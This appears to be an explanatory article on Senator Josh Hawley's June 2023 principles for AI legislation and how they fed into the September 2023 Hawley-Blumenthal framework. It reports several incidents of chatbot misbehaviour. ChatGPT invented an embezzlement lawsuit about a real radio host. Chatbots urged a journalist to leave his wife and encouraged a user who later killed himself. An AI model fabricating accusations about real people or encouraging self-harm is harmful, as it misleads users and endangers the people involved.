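# Senator Josh Hawley's June 2023 Principles for AI Legislation

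## Why did Hawley publish principles for AI laws in June 2023?

On 7 June 2023 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, published a one-page list of five principles for future United States laws on artificial intelligence (AI). He wanted to give people a right to sue AI companies, protect personal data, set age limits, block the movement of AI technology to and from China, and require licences for work on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) presented the list as a guide for later federal action.

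The timing had much to do with a Senate hearing three weeks earlier and with competition among senators to write the first major AI law. Four of the five principles take ideas from bills Hawley had written over the previous four years against social media companies and the flow of technology and data to China, and apply them to AI.

Hawley's five principles have no legal force and contain no definitions, dollar amounts or dates. A bill is a draft law, with a number and a committee to consider it, and it has to spell out who must do what. For example, Hawley's February 2023 bill on social media accounts, the U.S. Senate's *Making Age-Verification Technology Uniform, Robust, and Effective Act* (2023), or MATURE Act, defines a social media platform, lists the identity documents a platform must collect, and makes the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, responsible for enforcement.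 To pass the bill's audits, a platform needs 90% of sampled accounts to comply at first, then 95%, then all of them.

Hawley could push the principles from his position as ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. A ranking member cannot schedule hearings or votes alone, so Hawley's influence depended on working with the chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Axios' *Scoop* (2023), which broke the news of the principles, noted that the two got on unusually well for a right-wing populist and a liberal.

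### The legal terms

A private right of action is a provision in a law that lets a harmed person sue under that law. Without one, enforcement usually falls to a government agency. People can often still sue under older rules on negligence or defective products, but they have to fit their complaint to rules that legislators and judges made for other situations.

Section 230 is a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. At the May hearing, Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, objected that a mother could not sue a company if she told it three times that users of its app were bullying her child, got no answer, and the child committed suicide. In 2023 it was unclear whether the law covered chatbots, because a chatbot composes its answers rather than just passing on what someone else wrote. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's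 maker, OpenAI, did not think his industry could claim the protection, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence*.

Licensing means a company needs the government's permission before it develops or releases certain AI models. Graham compared it to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without approval from a federal commission. Much of the argument at the hearing was about whether to rely on licences, which apply before any harm occurs, or on lawsuits, which come afterwards.

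### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of AI systems' reliability. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), opens with Blumenthal playing a recording that sounded like him. He then told the room that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words.

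Blumenthal then proposed that AI companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He favoured restrictions or bans where the risk was extreme, and gave commercial invasions of privacy as an example. He also said that companies and their clients should be liable for the harm they cause, and that Congress should not repeat the mistake of Section 230. The chairman had therefore raised both liability and privacy before Hawley mentioned either. Hawley's list of 7 June has nothing on testing or researcher access, the parts of Blumenthal's opening that were most specific to AI.

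In his opening statement, Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, or like the atom bomb, with consequences that "continue to haunt us to this day". He said that nobody in the room knew and that the answer was partly up to Congress, but he made no proposals. His first questions were about manipulation. He cited research from MIT and Google in which a language model used the news a group of people consumed to predict how they would answer opinion surveys, and he asked what a campaign or a foreign government might do with such a tool. Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern. Hawley then asked about models trained on the personal data that Google and Meta collect, which he expected to make the fight for people's attention far more intense. The second principle, on personal data, addresses the same concern.

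The idea of licensing came mainly from Altman and Graham. Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government might require licences and tests for models above a threshold of capabilities. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the line should fall. Altman replied that the easiest measure was compute, the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He preferred to base the line on what a model can do, such as change people's behaviour or beliefs or help create new biological agents, though that was harder to define. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the line would face lighter rules. He also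 told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted the scheme for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023.

Marcus also supported an agency, and wanted any AI system to go through a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before it reached 100 million people. IBM's Montgomery told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary and that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest. Later, questioned by Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, Montgomery conceded that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) identified licensing as the clearest difference between the two companies.

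Late in the hearing, Hawley expressed scepticism about creating a new agency. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", though he allowed that this one might be different. Blumenthal, drawing on his years as a prosecutor, had just said that without money and scientific expertise, a new agency would be no match for the companies. Hawley suggested lawsuits instead, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He said Congress could create a federal right of action, open to class actions and to anyone harmed by an AI system, including through false medical or election information.

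Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people could already sue. Hawley answered that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but that no federal law guaranteed that a person harmed by generative AI could sue. Altman thought that existing laws would allow suits, and agreed that clearer laws would be good. Montgomery said that companies already could not use AI to avoid responsibility. If a company discriminated in lending or hiring, she said, it was responsible whether a person or a program made the decision.

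Marcus raised the most serious objection. He said lawsuits would make lawyers rich, could take a decade or more, and would not close gaps in the law. If a foreign government put out billions of false statements, for example, it was hard to say which law applied. He was also unsure whether Section 230 covered AI at all. Hawley replied that Congress could easily settle the Section 230 question by statute and that the threat of litigation was powerful in itself, asking how IBM would like a suit for $100 billion. Deterrence partly answers the complaint about delay, since a company may change its conduct long before any verdict. It does less about the gaps, because a company has little to fear from a suit when nobody can say who is at fault for which harm.

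Hawley's office emphasized the exchange in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), which quoted the call for lawsuits at length and left out the remarks about agencies. Three weeks later, the right to sue was first on his list, and licensing, which he had doubted, was fifth. He briefly justified licensing as a way to protect consumers and promote transparency, but did not name an office to issue the licences. The two ideas are compatible, since a right to sue gives the public a remedy if the licensing office is too lenient with the companies, but Hawley did not make that case in the release.

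### Hawley's earlier technology bills

Hawley had been trying to make technology companies easier to sue since at least 2019, and his first attempts were about political speech. In June 2019 he introduced a bill that would have removed Section 230 immunity from large companies unless an outside audit proved that their moderation was politically neutral (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Introduces Legislation to Amend Section 230 Immunity for Big Tech*, 2019). A year later he proposed that large platforms should keep the immunity only if they promised users to act in good faith. Platforms that broke the promise would have to pay $5,000 or the actual damages, whichever was higher (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Announces Bill Empowering Americans to Sue Big Tech Companies*, 2020).

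The closest model for the first principle is the *Federal Big Tech Tort Act* (2021), a U.S. Senate bill that shifted the focus from censorship to injury. Anyone who suffered physical or mental harm from using social media before the age of 16 could have sued the company, even if the service was only part of the cause. For each year of harm, the minimum damages would have been the company's American revenue for that year divided by its number of users in the month with the fewest users. A company with $40 billion in revenue and 200 million users would have owed each victim at least $200 a year. Actual damages would have replaced this small sum if they were higher, and victims could also have received punitive damages and lawyers' fees. A company would have had a defense if it had taken reasonable steps to check ages and had no reason to know that the user was under 16. Techdirt, a technology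 blog hostile to the bill, called it "performative nonsense" and noted that Republicans used to oppose new private rights of action.

Hawley next proposed an age limit for social media. The MATURE Act would have required anyone opening an account to give their full name, date of birth and a scan of a government ID to prove that they were at least 16. Parents could have sued over violations, but only those that occurred after the fourth official audit. The same month, Hawley introduced a bill giving parents the right to see and delete the data that companies held on their children, and to sue if a company refused, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bill Requiring Big Tech Companies Give Children's Data Back*.

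The China principle has the longest history. In May 2019 Hawley introduced a bill to require export licences for nearly 15 "core technologies", including AI and semiconductors, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Sen. Hawley Introduces Bill to Stop the Chinese Military's Acquisition* (2019). Another bill that November would have barred American companies from sending user data to China or storing it there, and Chinese companies from collecting more data on Americans than their services needed. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Introduces Bill to Address National Security Concerns* (2019) used TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, as a main example. His ban on TikTok on government devices became law on 29 December 2022, nearly three years after he first introduced it, and in January 2023 he proposed extending the ban to the whole country, according to the Office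 of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Buck Introduce New Bill to Ban TikTok in U.S.* (2023). The device ban was the only one of the bills described here that had become law by June 2023.

None of them would have made a company get permission to build a product. The 2019 export licences are loosely similar, but they cover selling a technology abroad, not developing it at home. Hawley seems to have taken the licensing item on his list from the hearing.

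### The letter to Meta and the race to write a law

The day before he published the principles, Hawley signed a letter with Blumenthal to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In February 2023 Meta had let approved researchers download its language model LLaMA, and within days somebody had put the full model on a file-sharing network. The senators asked nine questions about how Meta had weighed that risk, with answers due by 15 June (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they worried that nobody can recall a model once it is public, whereas OpenAI can update or restrict ChatGPT. They also reported that LLaMA would write a note from a pretend son asking for money, while ChatGPT refused.

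Researchers and open-source developers objected in VentureBeat. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, thought LLaMA was too small and weak for its release to be an unacceptable risk. He also thought it was often better to regulate how a technology is used than whether it is available, much as Montgomery had argued in May. He noted that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model. This makes Meta's decision look less important. It is also a problem for licensing, because an American licence does not bind a developer in Abu Dhabi.

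Hawley also had competition in Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had announced a plan for AI law on 13 April. Arnold & Porter's *AI … Is Here To Stay* (2023) summarised its four "guardrails" as the who, the what and the how of AI, plus one meant to align AI systems with American values. By May Schumer was meeting with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, to prepare a comprehensive bill. Other members had proposed narrower measures, such as labels on political advertisements made with AI, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and training for federal managers. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that Hawley did not want to be left out of an effort that Democrats were leading.

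Hawley gave Axios a similar account. He said any AI bill would have to go through the Judiciary Committee and his subcommittee, which amounted to claiming jurisdiction over the subject. He welcomed Schumer's interest, because a majority leader can bring a bill to a vote, but thought scepticism was "merited given his track record", since Schumer had not delivered a law on social media. He also wanted to move before the companies organised against new rules. Axios added that lobbying had already defeated attempts to subject social media to lawsuits, consent rules and age limits, three ideas also on Hawley's list.

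Heinrich was in less of a hurry, telling Roll Call that the Senate should act in that Congress but should understand the technology first. The working group was only starting a series of briefings for all 100 senators when Schumer set out his plan in more detail two weeks after Hawley's release, according to Fortune (2023). Hawley had told Axios to expect something significant from him and Blumenthal soon, and in September the two senators released their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal).

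## What did the five principles say, and how were they received?

Hawley gave each principle a sentence or two. American law already covered parts of what he wanted, but very little of the licensing idea. Congress would have had to settle basic questions before turning any of the principles into a statute.

### The right to sue

The first principle in Senator Josh Hawley's release would let "individual citizens" sue companies for "harm inflicted by AI models". Hawley did not list the harms. A chatbot can injure someone by recommending the wrong dose of a medicine, or damage a reputation by inventing a criminal record. Courts apply different rules to these harms, so legislators would have to specify whether a statute covers both and whether distress alone is enough to sue.

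Hawley wanted to hold "those corporations developing AI accountable", which suggests that the developer would pay for any harm. But the company that develops a model is often not the one that uses it. Suppose a bank buys a model from OpenAI, connects it to its customer records and wrongly turns down a loan. The mistake could come from the model, the records or the employee who typed the request, and he did not say how to divide the blame.

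He also left open what a plaintiff would have to prove. Under a negligence rule, the plaintiff must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, no matter how careful it was. The phrase "harm inflicted by AI models" sounds closer to strict liability, but it is too short to establish which rule he meant.

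In June 2023, people harmed by AI could turn to defamation and discrimination law, as well as the older rules on negligence and defective products. The main uncertainty was Section 230. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that a service loses its immunity if it "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful. In one housing case, Roommates.com kept its immunity for a text box where users described the roommate they wanted, but lost it for search tools it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

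When a chatbot invents a fact, nobody else has supplied the content, which is a reason to treat the company as the author. But a chatbot also works from other people's writing and responds to a user's request, somewhat like a search engine, which courts have protected from liability. The Congressional Research Service expected protection for chatbots to depend on the product and the legal claim. At the end of 2023, no court had decided whether the new chatbots were protected.

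Hawley's list proposes a right to sue but does not mention Section 230. If Congress created that right without mentioning Section 230, courts might decide that the older law's immunity limited the new right. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a week later would have removed the immunity for generative AI.

### Walters v. OpenAI

On 5 June 2023, two days before Hawley published the list, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia for defamation. In its article on Hawley's principles, The Washington Times (2023) mentioned the suit as an example of how courts might make AI policy if Congress did not.

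The dispute began on 3 May, when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun rights website, asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, was suing the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint and ChatGPT summarised them accurately, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after further requests it described a lawsuit that did not exist.

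In the invented suit, the foundation's founder accused Walters of embezzling its money and falsifying its records while serving as its treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either job, and nobody had accused him of any of this. Walters's lawyers wrote in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that ChatGPT also supplied the full text of the invented complaint. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it.

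OpenAI failed to get the case dismissed in January 2024, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the order at length and is scathing about the suit. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and was asking about a lawsuit more recent than ChatGPT's data.

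Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. His lawyers argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would invent stories about people, and that warnings were no excuse. They called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" who admits that a rumour may be untrue and repeats it anyway. Cason answered that this argument would make a developer liable for every mistake, no matter how hard it had tried to prevent them, which is strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. Because he was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

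Finally, Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damages. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

A federal right to sue would probably not have saved this case. Congress could have set a minimum payment, as Hawley proposed in his 2020 bill on social media companies, so that Walters did not need to show a loss. But Congress could not have removed the need to prove actual malice, because the Supreme Court bases that rule on the First Amendment, which binds Congress. A federal court might also have questioned whether Walters had suffered any real injury, since the only person known to have read the story did not believe it.

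A statute could do more for a private person with a real loss, especially if it defined reasonable care. Cason relied on unchallenged expert testimony that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet it. If Congress required particular tests before release, a plaintiff could compare the company's conduct with the law instead of with what its competitors do.

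Later cases give some support to Altman's view at the May hearing that people could already sue. In a 2025 case over a minor's conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge in Florida found it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care and let the claims proceed. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that courts were handling many such cases under ordinary law without addressing Section 230. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not tried to claim Section 230 immunity.

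In July 2026 a Delaware judge also refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false accusations of sexual assault that he attributes to its Bard chatbot. The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents for this early stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck may still lose, as Walters did when the judge looked at the evidence after his case had survived a motion to dismiss.

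### Personal data

The second principle would require AI companies to get people's permission before their models took in "sensitive personal data". Hawley also called for "stiff penalties for misuse", but it is unclear what counts as misuse. Axios, which saw the document before its release, described fines for collecting the data. "Misuse" could also refer only to what a company does with the data afterwards. A statute would have to specify whether the fines fall on the company that gathered the data, the one that trained the model or the one that runs the service.

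The United States had no general privacy law in June 2023, and Congress had failed to pass one for more than a decade, according to MeriTalk. Federal law protected particular kinds of information, such as medical records held by doctors and insurers, and some states had broader laws. In 2022 members of both parties had proposed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which included rules on AI and would have made companies assess the effects of their algorithms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would have enforced the bill. Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, told The Kansas City Star that it could have handled some of the problems of generative AI (*Josh Hawley's solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?*, 2023).

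Legislators did not agree on which data needed special protection. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A View from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, that Washington State had recently passed a health data law and that Nevada's legislature had just approved its own version, with narrower definitions and no private right of action. Hawley's release does not define "sensitive" or give examples.

Consent is harder to define, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text copied from the public web. For example, a woman might describe her cancer treatment on an open forum under her own name, and an AI company might copy the forum years later. She would have agreed to the forum's terms but never dealt with the AI company. If posting in public counts as consent, the principle would change little about how companies train models. Otherwise, the company would have to ask her and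 millions of other people for permission, or find and remove every post like hers.

The size of the penalty also matters. That same week, Microsoft agreed to pay $20 million, less than an hour's revenue, to settle an FTC complaint about children's data on its Xbox service. A stiff penalty for a company that large would probably have to be a share of revenue or a sum for each person affected.

### Age limits

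The FTC brought the Xbox case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which was the main federal law on children's use of online services. COPPA requires a company that runs a service for children under 13, or knows that a particular user is under 13, to get a parent's permission before collecting the child's personal information. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC alleged that Microsoft collected phone numbers before parents had given permission and kept data from children whose parents never finished signing them up.

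COPPA controls what a company does with a child's data, and a parent can consent to that use. Hawley wanted companies "proactively blocked from deploying or promoting these models to children", and he did not mention parental permission. Read literally, the principle would prevent a ten-year-old from using an AI reading tutor even if the child's parents and school approved and the tutor stored no data.

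The principle doesn't specify an age, although its heading calls for "age limits". Hawley referred to "minors", which usually means people under 18, and to "children" in the same sentence. His February bill on social media had set the limit at 16. OpenAI's terms at the time allowed users as young as 13 but required a parent's permission for those under 18. An age limit of 13 would therefore have changed those terms little, while a limit of 18 would have barred every high school student under 18 from ChatGPT.

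"Deploying to children" also needs a definition. A company that advertises a chatbot on a cartoon channel is clearly promoting it to children, but the rule's meaning is less clear for a search engine that adds AI answers for everybody. If the company only had to exclude users it knew were children, it could avoid the rule by never asking their age. If it had to check, it would need documents or face scans from adults as well, so Hawley's third principle could work against his second. A federal judge considering a California law on children's privacy made a similar point in September 2023. She wrote that age checks were "actually likely to exacerbate the problem" by making businesses collect more data, in a passage quoted by NetChoice, the technology trade group that brought the case.

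### Technology to and from China

The fourth principle combines two measures that Congress could pass separately. One would block "any importation of AI-related chips and technology from China", which would reduce American dependence on China. The other would prevent American companies from "aiding China's development of AI", which would slow a competitor.

The government had already acted on part of the second measure. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. It also restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make such chips. The limits on chip exports depended on a chip's computing power and how quickly it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon designed a slower chip for Chinese customers that stayed within the rules.

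These controls mostly covered hardware. They did not generally stop an American company from renting computing power to a Chinese customer over the internet, publishing research or running a laboratory in China. Microsoft had operated a research centre in Beijing since 1998, and a statute would have to specify whether the centre's work counted as aid to China if the results also improved Microsoft's products in the United States. It would also have to specify whether a company is responsible for help it did not intend to give, because Chinese developers could download Meta's LLaMA along with everyone else once the model was on a public file-sharing network.

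No general law banned imports of Chinese AI technology. A ban on Chinese AI chips alone would have had little immediate effect, since American companies designed the leading chips of 2023 and had most of them made in Taiwan. But "AI-related" is a broad term. Read strictly, Hawley's sentence would also keep out most iPhones, because Apple assembled them in China and each one contained a processor with a section built for AI tasks. A narrower statute would have to list the products it covered and specify whether "from China" refers to where a product is designed, where its chips are made or where it is assembled.

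### Licensing

Hawley's fifth principle was to "require generative entities working on generative AI models to obtain a license". "Generative entities" looks like a drafting error for companies or organisations. Axios described the licences as permission to create models, but "working on" is broader and could include testing a model or adapting one built by someone else. On that reading, a graduate student who adjusted LLaMA to summarise medical papers would need a licence.

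Hawley's licensing proposal has no threshold like the one Altman suggested in May, so OpenAI and a graduate student would face the same requirement. It also covers only generative AI, so a system that rejects job applicants or predicts crime would not need a licence unless it also produced text, images or something similar.

In June 2023 no federal law required a company to get permission before building an AI model, though some products containing AI did need approval, such as medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration reviews. To carry out the fifth principle, Congress would have had to create a licensing system, starting with an office to issue the licences and tests for applicants to pass. It would also have had to decide what to do about ChatGPT and other models already in use, and whether a licence gave a company any protection in court. Such protection would have weakened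 the first principle.

Three weeks after he proposed licensing, Hawley still distrusted agencies. He told The Kansas City Star that lawsuits were generally the more effective check on companies. He may have wanted licences only to supplement lawsuits, but the government would still have to issue them.

### The reaction in June 2023

The list itself received little public response. Fox News reprinted the five principles in full with some of Hawley's earlier remarks. The law firm Akin summarised them in one sentence, under the mistaken headline *Senate Republican Introduces Legislation on AI Guiding Principles* (2023). Neither quoted a company, a campaign group or another senator responding to the list.

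Hawley told Axios that he expected AI companies to "circle the wagons" as social media companies had. Zweifel-Keegan doubted that many Republicans would share Hawley's support for a private right of action. He also thought that a bill on these subjects would almost certainly have to go through the Senate Commerce Committee, whereas Hawley had emphasised his own Judiciary Committee. Hawley's good relationship with Blumenthal would not be enough if another committee controlled the bill.

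The Washington Times contrasted Hawley with Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee's intellectual property panel. Tillis had worked in the AI industry in the 1980s and signed up early for ChatGPT. At a hearing on the day Hawley published the list, Tillis put himself in the "good things that are going to happen category". He said AI would advance whether or not the United States took part, and that the question was whether the country would keep its lead. He also expected an "endless number of hearings" before Congress got the law right. His remarks, which were not a reply to Hawley, show that Republicans on the same committee disagreed about how urgent new rules were.

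Licensing AI already had organised opponents. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, published *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* on 5 June and co-hosted a debate on a new AI regulator the next day, according to the Technology Liberation Front's *Does the US Need a New AI Regulator?* (2023). Licensing also had some expert support. The director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that month that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. None of these was a response to Hawley's list in particular.

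The sharpest criticism of the right to sue that Hawley proposed also came before the list. In *Josh Hawley Wants the Government To Silence A.I*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason on 1 June, Soave (2023) responded to an interview in which Hawley worried that AI would manipulate people. Soave argued that lawsuits over misinformation would cripple the technology, and that people would disagree about what counted as misinformation. He added that regulation makes companies answer to politicians and officials rather than users. This last point applies better to licensing than to lawsuits, which users bring and judges and juries decide. His objection to misinformation suits is stronger, because the First Amendment protects some false statements and Hawley had spoken in May of letting people sue over false election information.

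Industry criticism became more specific once there was a bill. A week after the list, NetChoice attacked Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal on Section 230 in *Lawmakers' Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation*. It complained that the bill defined generative AI circularly, as an AI system that generates media, and could endanger autocorrect, search engines and content recommendations. The Congressional Research Service later confirmed that the bill was broad, since a service could lose its immunity in any claim involving its use of generative AI, even if another company had made the model.

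## How did the principles feed into the September 2023 framework?

The framework that Hawley and Blumenthal announced on 8 September 2023 covered all five subjects of Hawley's principles, though in narrower or softer terms. By then the two senators had introduced a short bill on Section 230 and held a July hearing where several of the changes first came up.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

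Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June, a week after Hawley released his principles. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), published by Hawley's office, Blumenthal called the bill "the first step in our effort to write the rules of AI".

The bill has two working paragraphs, which AGORA's *General AI Communications Act Immunity* (2023) reproduces. One would have stopped Section 230 from limiting any lawsuit or criminal charge against an online service over conduct involving its "use or provision" of generative AI. The other defines generative AI. The senators kept one protection, for services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

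Hawley's office said that the bill would empower people to sue, but the bill did not create the private right of action at the top of his list. It only removed a defence, so a plaintiff would still have needed a claim under another law, such as defamation or negligence. The bill would not have helped Mark Walters, for example, because OpenAI defeated his suit on ordinary defamation law.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, according to GovInfo (2023), the government's document service. Zweifel-Keegan had predicted this problem for Hawley in June. The committee had not taken up the bill by 13 December, when Hawley tried to bypass it by asking the whole Senate for unanimous consent. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) explains that a single senator can block such a request. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's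 senior Republican, did so.

In the debate (Congressional Record, 2023), Hawley described a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife, and another that had encouraged a user who then killed himself. He said that Johnson & Johnson stopped putting asbestos in baby powder once people sued, and that parents should have the same power over AI companies.

Cruz complained that no committee had debated the bill or heard testimony on it. He also feared that it would endanger the American lead in AI. He said investors had put over $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, more than 14 times what Chinese companies had received. He did not want to unleash "trial lawyers" on the whole industry. Hawley reminded him that he had recently favoured lawsuits over detailed regulation of technology companies. Cruz answered that he still did, but only if Congress aimed the lawsuits at particular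 harmful conduct. He would have preferred to take Section 230 immunity away from companies that censor their users.

Cruz had support from groups that seldom agree with each other. Two days earlier, a coalition had told Senate leaders in a letter that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation (R Street Institute, 2023). The signers included the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

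Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* expressed surprise at siding with Cruz. It agreed that weakening Section 230 would increase censorship, since a company that risks a lawsuit over a user's post has a reason to delete it. But it argued that Cruz's own plan was unconstitutional because it would force websites to carry speech they did not want. It also asked what law Microsoft had broken when its chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife, and noted that the journalist had repeatedly prodded the chatbot.

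Another weakness in Hawley's case was that he gave conflicting accounts of Section 230. In a December speech, he told the Senate that it prevented parents from suing over a chatbot that recommended suicide. Yet in May he had told Altman that the law did not protect OpenAI, and in the December speech he said that every AI company he had asked agreed. If they were right, the bill would have changed little for chatbots. It would have mattered more to services that host other people's posts and also use generative AI. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

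### The July hearing

The subcommittee held a hearing on 25 July 2023, four days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows that Blumenthal already had much of the framework in mind. He listed the "core standards" on which he saw bipartisan agreement: licences for high-risk AI development, testing and audits, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, watermarks, disclosure when AI is in use, and data for researchers. All but the limit on nuclear warfare appeared in the framework six weeks later. Hawley named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities. He also returned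 to the right to sue, saying that people's other rights "don't mean anything" if they cannot get into court to enforce them.

The witnesses gave stronger reasons for licensing than Hawley had in June. Amodei said that AI could already, though unreliably, fill in some of the steps in making a biological weapon that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. He saw a substantial risk that it would supply all the missing steps within two or three years. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by government security experts. Bengio wanted developers to hold licences that obliged them to assess and reduce possible harm. Russell also supported licences, and said the government should force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, such as a rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons. He argued that the threat of withdrawal would give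 companies a strong incentive to understand how their systems work.

Hawley also raised two of his principles with the witnesses. He asked Amodei whether the United States should limit or ban components from China. Amodei said he did not know much about that issue, and that it was worth thinking "in the other direction", about where American technology ends up. The later framework left out the import ban and kept the limits on transfers abroad.

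Hawley then asked whether Congress should give Americans a property right in their data and make AI companies pay to use it. Bengio replied that a model's output could not always be traced to particular data, because the model combines information from many sources. This is a serious problem for payments based on outputs, but a lesser one for Hawley's consent rule, since a company can ask permission before training without having to trace outputs.

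Blumenthal asked whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as happens in aviation, and the witnesses nodded. He also said that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate, and that private lawsuits are a good check on this.

### The September framework

The framework is also a single page with no legal force. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office lists licensing first and legal accountability second, whereas Hawley had put licensing last.

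| Subject | Hawley's principles, June 2023 | Joint framework, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Individuals could sue companies for "harm inflicted by AI models" | Victims could sue over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms that courts recognise; the oversight body could also enforce the law; Section 230 would not apply to AI |
| Personal data | AI models could not harvest "sensitive personal data" without consent; "stiff penalties for misuse" | Consumers would have "control" over how AI systems use their personal data |
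| Children | Companies could not deploy or promote generative AI to children | "Strict limits" on generative AI "involving kids" |
| China | No imports of AI chips and technology from China; no American help for China's AI development | No import ban; limits on transfers of advanced AI, hardware and other technology to China, Russia, other adversaries and serious human rights abusers |
| Licensing | Anyone working on generative AI models would need a licence | Licensing for developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition; an independent oversight body would run it |

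The framework would have extended the right to sue beyond generative AI, which was all the June bill covered. It would have denied Section 230 protection to AI in general, including systems that sort or recommend what others have written.

The framework extends the data principle from sensitive data to all personal data. But "control" could mean only that people may ask a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it, which is weaker than requiring the company to ask them first. The senators also left out the stiff penalties.

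The licensing proposal changed the most. Under the framework, developers would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern their data properly and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences, and its staff would follow strict rules on conflicts of interest. A graduate student adapting a small model to summarise medical papers would probably no longer need a licence. But the senators wrote that companies must "register", which could mean anything from filing a form to waiting for approval. CSET said more generally that Congress would need to define the key elements of a licensing scheme.

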